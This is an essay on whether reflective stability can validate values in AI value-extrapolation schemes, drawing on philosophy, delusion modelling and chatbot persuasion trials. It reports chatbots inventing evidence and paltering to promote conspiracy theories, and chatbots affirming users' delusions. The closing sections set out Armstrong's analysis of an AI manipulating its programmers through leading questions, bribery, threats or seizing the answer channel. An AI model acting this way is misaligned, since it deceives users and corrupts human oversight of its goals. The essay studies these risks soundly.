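Sometimes reflection reveals a conflict but doesn't settle it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a man with three convictions: that he may not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. He can't keep all three. If he gives up the second, he will donate the money, and if he gives up the third, he can buy the suit with a clear conscience. Either way he becomes consistent, so both outcomes would pass the test.

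In all these cases, the person already holds a standard that their mistake violates. The test is much less useful when the mistake is in the standard itself. The man who fears his neighbours may have a standard of evidence that makes an exception for soup from his own kitchen. By that standard, both his fear and the way he arrived at it are reasonable.

It also matters whether the simulator uses the person's standards from before or after the simulation. Using the later standards makes the test too easy to pass. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. The earlier standards would protect you from this, but they would also block a lot of honest learning, since the hunter-gatherer Fred has no standards yet for judging arguments about AI. A cautious simulator could require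 approval by both sets of standards. That seems the best version of the test, although the frightened man would still pass it.

### More than one place to stop

Yudkowsky wants his machine to ask humanity how it wants its wishes extrapolated, and to adopt the answer. He concedes that machines with different starting rules may end up with different final rules, each the best by its own criterion.

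For example, suppose a hundred people must choose between counting everyone's wishes equally and weighting them by strength. Sixty mildly prefer equal counting, with a strength of 1, and forty strongly prefer weighting, with a strength of 3. If the machine starts by counting everyone equally, equal counting wins 60 to 40. If it starts by weighting wishes by strength, weighting wins 120 to 60. Each rule is stable because it wins under its own count, so the result depends on which rule the programmers chose first.

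Yudkowsky suggests that the machine could survey the possible starting and final rules, work out what humane philosophers would think of them, and see whether one stands out. If several remain, he doesn't much mind which one we get, provided it leads to a "Nice Place to Live". This is a fair answer if all the remaining outcomes are decent, since people already live good lives under different constitutions. But somebody has to judge whether an outcome is nice, and the stability of the rules doesn't help with that.

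Yudkowsky sees a similar difficulty in having the machine give more weight to wiser people. The machine would need a definition of wisdom. It can't use the one you would choose if you were wiser, because it would already need a definition to work out what a wiser version of you would be like. He illustrates the problem with the nonsense word "flongy". Nobody can find out what it means by asking what they would take it to mean if they were flongier.

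His solution is to extrapolate one step at a time. The machine predicts how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then how the resulting wiser person would define it, and so on, keeping track of the growing distance from you. He argues that the process has to start from your present self because there is no outside source of wisdom to start from instead.

This removes the circularity, but the result still depends on where you start. Suppose one islander thinks wisdom means knowing when to doubt, and another thinks it means remembering faithfully what the ancestors taught. At each step, the first gets better at judging when to doubt, while the second becomes more faithful and defines faithfulness more strictly. Each approves of every step they take, but they end up further apart. Someone can improve by their own standards at every step and still not arrive at the best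 values they could have reached.

### Advice for someone you think is wrong

A thought experiment in the same essay offers a way to check the starting point. Yudkowsky imagines that programmers from al-Qaeda are building a superintelligent machine and are careful enough to worry about their own mistakes. One of them asks what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew building the same thing. Telling him to study the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. They need advice that he has some reason to accept and that would help even a man who is wrong about nearly everything, and they should then follow it themselves.

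Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate his volition rather than trust his present self, and to include everyone else's volition in case his own errors were too fundamental.

Asking someone how a stranger with the same belief should test it is a better safeguard than asking whether they approve of their own values, because they have to choose a procedure they would trust even if a person they consider deluded were using it. A man who fears that his neighbours are poisoning his soup might recommend that a stranger with the same fear send a sample to a laboratory that neither side controls. One could then ask him to do the same. He may reply that his case is different, but he would have to say why, and the stranger could give the same reason.

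The procedure works only for people who can imagine being wrong. Each side may also accept it because they expect it to prove them right. The programmers in the story want the extrapolation to go far enough for everyone to see that Islam is true, and an atheist might agree to extrapolate just as far because he expects everyone to see that it is false. Still, they would have agreed on a procedure before knowing its result, which neither could do by consulting only himself.

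### Coherent people with terrible aims

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that people's reasons for action depend on what they value, once their values are consistent with one another and with the facts. In her view, nothing is valuable independently of anyone's valuing it. Critics often cite an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs about suffering and no other value that conflicts with his cruelty. He is also pleased with his character and the upbringing that produced it, so his values meet both of Street's conditions.

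Street accepts that a Caligula whose values survived reflection would have reason to torture people. She adds that his reasons needn't be ours, and that we could condemn him and would be right to stop him. This reply defends a theory about reasons well, but it would be less reassuring to anyone living near a machine that acts on whatever values survive reflection. Reflection can show at most what Caligula really wants, not whether anyone should help him get it.

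A better defence of the test is that real cruel people are seldom as consistent as the imaginary Caligula. Many of them hold false beliefs about their victims, want someone's love or respect, or would hate to be treated the same way. Any of these can lead them to change their values when they reflect. Caligula is a problem for the test because the philosophers who invented him removed everything an argument could appeal to. So the test probably works better for most people than his case suggests, but nobody knows how many exceptions there are.

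Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on Wednesday. Sharon Street defended the possibility that such a man makes no mistake. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to her, begins with the version in which his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily books a painful operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. Street herself pointed out that his earlier and later selves are in effect at war.

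A simulator would accept his indifference if it tested him on Monday but reject it if it tested him on Tuesday. It would therefore be sensible to test a person at many times and accept only what they endorse every time. This would rule out his indifference, but not that of a man who remained indifferent throughout Tuesday, even during the operation.

Some people would call this second man irrational because his values contain an arbitrary exception, and would say we should prefer simple aims for the same reason we prefer simple theories. If he agrees, he has found the error by his own standards, but if he doesn't, the simulator is applying its own standard to him. A preference for simplicity also wouldn't help with Caligula, since "make others suffer" is as simple as "make others happy".

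Bertrand Russell raised a related objection to the theory that a belief is true if it fits with enough other beliefs. One could invent a consistent story in which Bishop Stubbs, a respectable Victorian historian, was hanged for murder, but the story would still be false. This objection applies directly to the beliefs behind a person's values, such as the belief about the soup, but less clearly to the values themselves. Street would say that no fact about what is valuable is independent of Caligula's values in the way that the bishop's actual death is independent of the story.

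### Carlsmith's three objections

Carlsmith had long been inclined to think that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. He came to think this view can't provide the authoritative standard people hope for, because it is circular, indeterminate and too passive.

The circularity appears when we ask which idealisation to use. He considers three ways of choosing one. We could pick a process without consulting the person, such as giving them all the facts. But if facts alone can't tell a person what to want, having every fact won't settle a conflict between two things they want for their own sake. We could use the process the person prefers now. But people are conflicted about this too, and their present preference would become the one thing nobody could criticise. Or we could use the process their idealised self would prefer, but then we need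 to know which idealised self to ask.

Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or faulty logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose you are an altruist and know the novel would do this to you. You would call the effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. A simulator can't work out whether to include the book in your education by thinking harder about it. One possible test is whether the author could have used the same method to persuade you of anything at all, which would suggest a trick. Carlsmith considers this test too narrow, since some harmful messages might work only because of their content. He also notes that love of one's home town fails the test, because most people would have loved another town if they had grown up there.

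The best reply to his argument, raised in a discussion of it, is to take small steps. You may not trust a vastly more intelligent version of yourself, but you probably trust yourself after a good night's sleep. The rested version can decide on the next improvement, and the improved version can decide on the one after that. This avoids the circle because somebody who already exists approves every step. The person who proposed it admitted that even simple steps involve value judgments and may shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. For example, sleep might make you more patient and less angry, and whether that is an improvement depends on what you were angry about.

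Taking small steps also doesn't settle when to stop reflecting. Carlsmith considers the rule that something is valuable if ten copies of him would want it after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. He then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or check the checkers. It is reasonable in practice to stop once further checking no longer changes the answer, but the answer can also stop changing because all the checkers share the same mistake.

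Carlsmith's second objection, indeterminacy, is that the result of reflection may depend on accidents such as the order in which someone reads books or has experiences. This seems the least troubling of the three, and he offers a reply. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats. If all the versions agree that something would be a mistake, he has a good reason to avoid it, even if they disagree about much else. A simulator could therefore limit itself to acting where the versions agree. This might not help with the frightened man, though, because all versions of him might agree about the neighbours.

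The third objection is that someone who always defers to an idealised self never decides anything. If you believe you should do whatever you would do with full information, that rule stops helping once you have the information. The rule then amounts to doing whatever you would do in your present situation, so you still have to choose. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and don't just discover them. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend may refuse to follow such a self.

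One can reply that the idealised person needn't consult a theory, since they could just find that they want one thing more than another. Carlsmith accepts that views based on desire avoid the problem in its pure form, but his point about the friend still favours treating idealised selves as advisers whom the actual person can overrule. A delusion may lead someone to overrule good advice, so this approach protects a person's authority over their own life better than it protects them from error.

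### A necessary test

The most common fallback position is that reflective stability is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a value, so values that fail the test are suspect and values that pass still need other support. This answers most of the objections above, since none of them shows that we should act on values a person would reject on reflection.

Even this weaker claim has exceptions. The Fred who hopes to become pitiless is fond of Steve, and this fondness fails the test by his own standards, though it is probably the best thing about him. If the simulator had to remove values that fail the test, Steve would die. It is safer to require the simulator to leave such values in place but not act on them. Fred then keeps his fondness and can go on arguing with himself about it.

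### How a careful reasoner can hold a delusion

A delusion may survive even long and careful reasoning. *Everything is connected* (Adams, Vincent and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer model that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given its own assumptions about the world. Under some conditions, the model still developed delusions.

The model uses active inference, a theory that treats perceiving and acting as kinds of inference. The simulated agent plays a card game for 250 rounds. In each round, an adviser recommends a blue or a green card, and the agent picks one and learns whether the pick was correct. A trustworthy adviser is right 90% of the time, and an untrustworthy one is wrong 90% of the time. Before the round ends, the agent estimates whether the adviser was trustworthy.

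The agent's distrust of the adviser can reinforce itself in two ways. Each time the agent distrusts the adviser, it becomes more likely to do so again, whether or not this helped. Its estimate of the adviser's trustworthiness also depends partly on its own attitude, so distrust lowers that estimate, which then makes the distrust seem more justified.

In one set of runs the adviser was untrustworthy for the first 125 rounds and trustworthy for the rest. An agent that clung to its first impression would be wrong in about half of all rounds. The results depended on how reliable the agent took the feedback to be, whether it formed habits, and whether it had a mood:

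| Assumed reliability of feedback | Habits | Mood | Estimates of the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | none | accurate, before and after the change |
| 75% | yes | none | wrong in 41.2% of rounds, mostly without near-certainty |
| 75% | yes | slightly negative | wrong in 45.2% of rounds, and almost certain |
| 60% | no | none | never wrong, though often unsure |

Adams and colleagues count the third agent as deluded. In these runs, they define an agent as deluded when more than 33% of its estimates are false, it holds more than 66% of the false ones with over 80% confidence, and more than 66% of the false ones are followed by another false estimate. The fourth agent shows that distrust of the feedback isn't enough by itself to produce false beliefs. It trusted the feedback least but had no habits to rely on instead.

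The researchers then simulated 972 agents with varied settings. In the version with emotions and a changing adviser, 407 of them made at least some false estimates and 31, or 3.2%, became deluded, compared with 1.0% without emotions. They also gave each agent a delusion score based on how often it was wrong, how sure it was and how rarely it recovered. The score was higher in agents that took the feedback to be less reliable (a correlation of −0.64 with perceived reliability), had more confidence in their own course of action (0.48) and formed habits more easily (−0.20 with resistance to habits). The strength of an agent's mood had almost no effect on the score, but whether the mood was negative or positive largely determined whether the agent wrongly distrusted or wrongly trusted the adviser.

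Adams and colleagues describe the deluded agents as trapped in "basins of attraction", like a ball in a valley that rolls back to the same place after a small push. Several moderate changes reinforced one another to create such a basin, and no single setting was both necessary and sufficient.

The agents also rarely recovered from their delusions without help. To imitate antipsychotic drugs, the researchers lowered an agent's confidence in its own course of action once it had made ten false estimates. The number of deluded agents fell from 31 to 5. The treated agents' habits were as strong as before, but their beliefs began to respond to evidence again.

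The deluded agents made no errors of calculation. If one of them could check its reasoning by its own standards, it would find that every conclusion followed from its assumptions. Its belief would be reflectively stable but false. Well-founded beliefs are stable too, so stability can help us tell lasting beliefs from passing opinions, but not well-founded beliefs from delusions.

Changing the facts and watching whether a person's belief changes is a more informative test than asking him whether he is satisfied with his reasons. For the first 125 rounds, the first and third agents in the table both distrusted the adviser, and both were mostly right, so nobody could have told from their steadiness which of them was heading for a delusion. Once the adviser became trustworthy, only the first agent noticed. A simulator could run the same test on a simulated person. If the man still fears poison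 in a version of his life where the neighbours moved away years ago and he grows all his own food, his fear doesn't depend on evidence about the neighbours. The test is harder to apply to a value that doesn't depend on any fact, because there is nothing to change.

The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in people. For simplicity, the agent in effect meets a new adviser each round and carries over only its habits. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained why memory, further reasoning and other people's opinions fail to correct real delusions. A reflecting person would use these resources, so a simulated person may be able to correct a delusion in ways that the agent can't.

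### What happens when people reconsider

Experiments with real people show some of the strengths and weaknesses of reflection. Several concern a rule of rational choice called the independence axiom. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and you can choose between two options. The first pays $1 million whichever ticket is drawn. The second pays $5 million on ten of the tickets, nothing on one, and $1 million on the other 89. Many people take the certain million. Now suppose the 89 tickets pay nothing under either option. The choice is then between $1 million on eleven tickets and $5 million on ten, and many people prefer the $5 million. The axiom forbids this combination of choices. The 89 tickets pay the same under both options each time, so they shouldn't affect which one you choose.

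Reflection is supposed to work as it did for the statistician Leonard Savage, who made the axiom famous but broke it when he first met a problem like this. After working through the problem with numbered tickets, he changed one of his choices and said he had corrected an error.

Other people are less easily persuaded. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave such problems to people without training in decision theory, along with written arguments for and against the axiom. Many of those who had violated the axiom continued to violate it. By contrast, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants, with money at stake, which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries, and the researchers pointed out any conflicts and let them reconsider. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised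 their choices to fit.

The two studies differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but they suggest that people may treat the same inconsistency as a mistake or a reasonable exception, depending partly on whether they have already committed to the rule. In a long simulation, the order in which someone meets a principle and its counterexamples could then affect whether they keep the principle or accept the counterexamples.

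Choosing can itself change what people value. Adams and colleagues recount that people tend to rate an option more highly after they have chosen it, even when the choice was random, but not when a computer made it for them. The effect is stronger when people were unsure how much they valued the options. A simulated person who tentatively adopts a philosophy in the first year may therefore like it better in the second simply because they adopted it.

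People will even defend choices they never made. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked people how much they agreed with moral statements on a paper survey. A trick in the survey then reversed two of the statements, so that people's answers expressed the opposite opinion. When the researchers asked them to explain their views, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the position they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

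In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some of the answers that 140 people had given about political issues. The participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had shifted toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had been asked to give reasons for the altered answers. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. In that experiment, people with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

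This is a problem for a test that relies on a person's approval. In these experiments, explaining a planted view made people hold it more strongly, even though explaining a view looks like a way of examining it. People also need to know what the process was before they can approve of it, and these people were wrong about what they had thought a few minutes earlier. A simulated person would need a reliable record of what they used to think and what had changed their mind. The finding about analytical skill is more encouraging, since a simulated person who thinks more clearly might notice more of the changes.

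A laboratory session can show that an error is possible and how quickly it can take hold, but not what would happen over several centuries. If a hundred sessions each shifted someone's opinion by one point in a random direction, the opinion would typically end up about ten points from where it began. If each shift made another in the same direction more likely, as in the card player's habit of distrust, the opinion could end up nearly a hundred points away. A week's follow-up doesn't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

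The researchers in the Swedish studies also knew which answers they had altered, because they had kept the originals. Someone alone in a simulation could discover a similar shift in their views only if an outsider had kept an unaltered copy of the earlier ones, and if the person in the simulation was still willing to believe that copy.

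## Chatbots that change beliefs, and the line between teaching and indoctrination

The Swedish researchers shifted people's opinions by secretly altering a record of them. A simulator could also change a person's beliefs openly, by arguing with them. Since 2024, psychologists have measured how well chatbots do this with real people. Participants in these trials could close the browser or ask a friend, which a simulated person may be unable to do. Even so, the trials are the best evidence of what happens when an AI tries to correct someone's beliefs.

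### Arguing with believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory, such as one about the 2020 election or COVID-19. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then received the participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to talk them out of the belief. They exchanged three rounds of messages in about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

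In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who argued with the chatbot than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who argued with the chatbot moved below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Belief had not significantly recovered two months later. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

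These figures need some caution because *Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. According to Phelan, who summarised the notice for the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The main analyses of Costello and colleagues' corrected dataset of September 2026 include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The average reduction is still about 20% and still lasts two months.

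Most participants still believed their theory, but less firmly. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton compares such theories to junk food that leaves people hungry. He thinks the longings that drew people to the theory remain after the belief weakens. If so, correcting a belief can leave the values behind it in place but unsatisfied, and the person may look for another theory.

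### What did the persuading

The chatbot might have succeeded because it was friendly, because people trust machines, or because it had good evidence. To find out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one possible cause at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The first experiment gave these results:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
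|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| The model aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The model's replies are half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model uses no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the model told stories, acknowledged people's feelings and asked them to think of those the events had hurt. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

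In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message written for that participant, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. After accounting for initial beliefs and the control group, the single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect.

The first experiment could not detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so friendliness or length may still matter a little. The version without facts also lacked sources and reasoning, so we can't tell which omission mattered. But the main result fits with other work. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin and colleagues) found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) found that it can reduce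 beliefs deeply tied to religious and ethnic identity.

The method works even when there is little evidence to present. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested it soon after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants held conspiracy beliefs about events that the authorities were still investigating. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the chatbot acknowledged when there was too little information to draw a conclusion and asked people to examine their own reasoning. Their belief in the theories fell. This suggests that a simulator can weaken an unfounded belief without claiming to know the truth.

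Evidence also seems to drive political persuasion. In a study published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Costello and colleagues note that the most effective instruction was to use many facts and a lot of evidence. But Hackenburg's team found that the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate, apparently because models asked to produce many facts run out of true ones.

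Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Losing an argument to such a system is therefore weak evidence that the system is right.

### The same method in the other direction

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that were allowed to lie while arguing for or against conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions.

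One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the chatbot supplied invented evidence. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. They found the chatbots arguing each side about equally unbiased.

The researchers then told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when told to argue against the theory, but now raised it by only 4.6 points when told to argue for it, partly because it didn't do so in about 15% of those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it still persuaded some people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. This is called paltering, and fact-checking each statement won't reveal it.

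Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but most of the tested models did not resist them.

Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. When the researchers revealed the deception and a chatbot corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. This drop shows that these beliefs could still respond to evidence, though it wasn't a fair comparison of the two sides because people had just learned that one had misled them.

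Chatbots can alter memories too. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reports, in Russian, on an experiment in which 180 people read an article and some then discussed it with a chatbot that mixed in false details. This group had the most false memories of the article and remembered the least of what it said. Reading a misleading AI summary had a smaller effect, which may have been due to chance. A simulated person who has talked with a teacher for years may therefore misremember what they believed at the start.

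### Chatbots that agree with delusions

A chatbot can also harm people by agreeing with what they already believe. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was psychotic, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it had sent him admiring and encouraging replies.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in 2025 talking with ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. According to the *New York Times*, he asked more than fifty times whether this was real, and ChatGPT kept assuring him that it was. He began to give up the belief when he described the discovery to another company's chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly not real.

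Cases like these can't show how often chatbots cause delusions, and Chail might have gone to Windsor without a chatbot. The Brooks case does show a problem with letting people check their own beliefs. Brooks checked his more often than most people would. But if a source makes the same error every time, asking it fifty times is no more useful than asking once, so he needed a source with different faults.

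### Four tests of indoctrination

Philosophers of education have long disagreed about what distinguishes indoctrination from teaching. They have looked for the difference in the content of the lesson, the method, the teacher's intention, and the state of the pupil's mind afterwards.

To compare these tests, take the man who believes his neighbours are poisoning his soup, and suppose the soup is safe. A simulator could write the belief that the soup is safe directly into the simulated man's mind. It could instead show him laboratory reports and let him question them, or show him the same reports in whatever order is most likely to convince him.

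Antony Flew defended the content test. He thought indoctrination involves doctrines, meaning beliefs that are false or that nobody knows to be true, usually as part of an ideology. By this test, none of the three simulators indoctrinates the man, because a laboratory can establish whether soup contains poison. But suppose a biology teacher punishes every question about evolution until the pupils stop asking. What they believe is true, yet they seem as indoctrinated as any pupil of a strict sect. The content test also counts against teachers who discuss a religious doctrine openly. The test is more useful as a warning that some subjects need extra care.

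Under the method test, which is associated with Willis Moore and other philosophers, teaching is indoctrination if it bypasses the pupil's reason. Inserting the belief fails this test because the man never gets to assess it. Showing him the reports passes, as long as he gets honest answers to his questions.

Whether the simulator can fairly choose the order of the evidence depends on how he reasons. Suppose three reports each triple the odds that the soup is safe, and three others each cut them to a third. If he starts undecided and considers all six, he ends at 50% whatever the order. But if he stops reading once he is 90% sure, two favourable reports at the start are enough, because they bring the odds to 9 to 1. Two unfavourable ones would make him equally sure of the opposite, so the simulator decides what he will believe by choosing the order, even though each report is honest.

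The usual counterexample to the method test is a small child, who must learn not to touch a hot stove before they can weigh reasons. The hunter-gatherer Fred is in a similar position when he first hears about AI. He has to take some things on trust before he can judge the rest, so a strict version of the test would make it impossible to teach him.

Ivan Snook held that a teacher indoctrinates by intending the pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. John White also judged indoctrination by the teacher's intention. This test works for the example of the child, since a good parent hopes that the child will later understand about stoves. But a teacher who grew up in a closed community may sincerely think she is giving her pupils all the evidence and still pass on beliefs they can't question.

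With an AI, the relevant intentions are most clearly those of the people who build and instruct it. The trials suggest that these intentions are hard to infer from the results, since beliefs changed about as much when a model was told to inform as when it was told to persuade. Two designers could also put the man's reports in the same order, one because it is clearest and the other because it makes him stop reading in time. Even inserting the belief could pass this test if the designer wanted the man to keep checking his soup.

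Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena identify indoctrination by its result, which is that teaching leaves someone closed-minded, unable or unwilling to take reasons against the belief seriously. It therefore matters how strongly the simulator makes the man believe the soup is safe. If it makes him completely certain, with a probability of 1, no evidence can move him under the rules of probability. If it makes him 95% sure, his odds that the soup is safe are 19 to 1. Suppose he then notices a strange smell that is ten times as likely if the soup is poisoned. The odds fall to 19 to 10, so he is about 66% sure and may sensibly send the soup to a laboratory.

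Closed-mindedness is the most useful of the four signs because someone can test for it after the lesson. But the test doesn't detect plain deception. The participants who came to believe in conspiracy theories dropped those beliefs when they heard the truth, so the lies hadn't made them closed-minded. The test can also lead people to blame a teacher for a pupil who was closed-minded from the start, as the man with the soup was.

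We can define indoctrination by whether it bypasses or disables a person's judgment, which combines the tests of method and result. By this definition, inserting a belief is indoctrination even if the belief is true and the man can question it later. The simulator could reduce the harm by telling him what it had done and showing him the reports. But he would then be examining the evidence for something he already believed, which the people in the Swedish experiments did poorly.

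### Keeping values fixed

In *Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong considers a machine that only answers questions and whose answers might mislead people. He suggests giving it the goal of making people's beliefs on a question as accurate as possible while leaving their values unchanged, or almost unchanged. This would rule out a true answer that turned the listener into a fanatic.

The apparent power of this idea made Armstrong suspect that beliefs and values are hard to tell apart, and behaviour alone can't separate them. Another participant asked how the machine would avoid repeating its programmers' ideology. The proposal doesn't solve this problem, because someone must still decide which beliefs count as accurate.

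Fred's belief about his grandfather's spirit shows the difficulty. If "guard the box" counts as a value, correcting the belief either breaks the machine's rule or leaves Fred guarding a box he knows is empty. If only "be loyal to Grandfather" counts, the machine may correct the belief and let the guarding lapse. The result depends on how finely someone has described Fred's values.

The rule would also prevent some good changes. A person who learns how much a careless remark hurt a friend may come to care more about kindness. If caring more counts as a change of values, the machine would have to withhold this accurate information. Allowing small changes helps only if someone keeps a running total. A machine allowed to strengthen a value by 1% in each conversation could roughly double that value's strength in seventy conversations, since 1.01 to the power of 70 is about 2.

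Still, the proposal seems worth keeping for narrow questions. Telling someone whether their soup is safe shouldn't change their political views, and a simulator could compare what they care about before and after the answer. A large, unexplained change would be a reason to inspect the answer, even if nobody could draw an exact line between the person's beliefs and values.

### Information the person could have rejected

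Another possible safeguard would let the simulator supply only information that the person could have found without it and could have rejected.

Any doctor could have told Lonnie, the homesick traveller, that he was dehydrated, and he could have ignored the advice. The conspiracy believers could in principle have found much of the chatbot's evidence in public sources, and many of them rejected it. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 77% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale didn't cross to the other side after the full conversation.

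The rule is harder to apply to Fred. Nobody on his islands could have told him anything about AI, so under the rule he couldn't answer the question that the simulator wants to ask him. If the rule counted whatever a helpful visitor might have told him as something he could find, it would exclude very little, because a visitor might tell him almost anything.

Being able to reject information is also a doubtful sign of good teaching. The man with the soup can reject every laboratory report, perhaps because of his illness. Someone who understands an arithmetic proof can't sincerely reject it, but hasn't been indoctrinated. A better test is whether the person would have rejected the information if it had been false.

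In the conspiracy trials, people accepted invented evidence about as readily as real evidence, because they couldn't check it during the conversation. A simulator could test for the same weakness by giving one copy of the man the true lesson and another copy an equally skilful false one. If both copies believe what they hear, their agreement is weak evidence of what the man would conclude by his own judgment.

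### Steering the answers

These safeguards depend on the simulator applying them. An AI that learns its own goals from people's answers may have an incentive not to. In Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), a machine assigns equal probability to two possible goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it serves the correct goal. The machine can ask its programmer which goal is correct, and it has already calculated that the answer will be "cake".

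If it asks, it will care only about cake and bake one, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains undecided, and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would be eager to hear "cake" and might go to some trouble to get that answer.

Armstrong lists ways in which a clever machine could do this:

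- It could put certain questions to certain people, or wait until they are tired.
- It could use ambiguous words or leading questions.
- It could pick examples that produce the reaction it wants. People tend to respond differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar.
- In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

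To remove the incentive, Armstrong requires that no action change what the machine expects to conclude about its values. He writes this as E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u)), where P(C(u)) is the probability that u is the correct set of values, a is any action, and E is the average over the answers that might follow. If the machine can predict that it will hear "cake", it must already value cake. It can still learn from answers it can't predict.

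This requirement isn't quite enough. Suppose the machine can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know whether cake or death is the easier one to make. Someone reliable would tell it that the right one is whichever is harder. Hearing this would leave the odds between cake and death even, so the requirement holds. But the machine would then make one of the harder thing, for a value of 1, while staying ignorant and making three of the easier thing has an expected value of 1.5, so it again prefers not to hear. Armstrong therefore extends the requirement to hold given any fact h: E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h).

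He admits it isn't clear how to build such a machine, and offers a simpler one that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its goal changes from u to v, it subtracts what it expects to achieve under v and adds what it would have expected under u without the change, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. But it also has no incentive to learn what its values should be, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

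A simulator that chooses Fred's lessons is in much the same position as the machine with the cakes. If Fred would be easier to please once he lost interest in his box, the simulator may favour lessons that have that effect. Under Armstrong's requirement, such a predictable result couldn't count as a discovery about Fred. The simulator would have to discount an answer to the extent that it had produced the answer itself.

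### Satisfied people as evidence

Asking people whether they are satisfied wouldn't expose this kind of steering. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran argue that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including with AI. A system can therefore give people exactly what they want either by serving the wishes they already had or by shaping those wishes to fit what it provides. Both systems score the same if the only measure is whether people get what they say they want.

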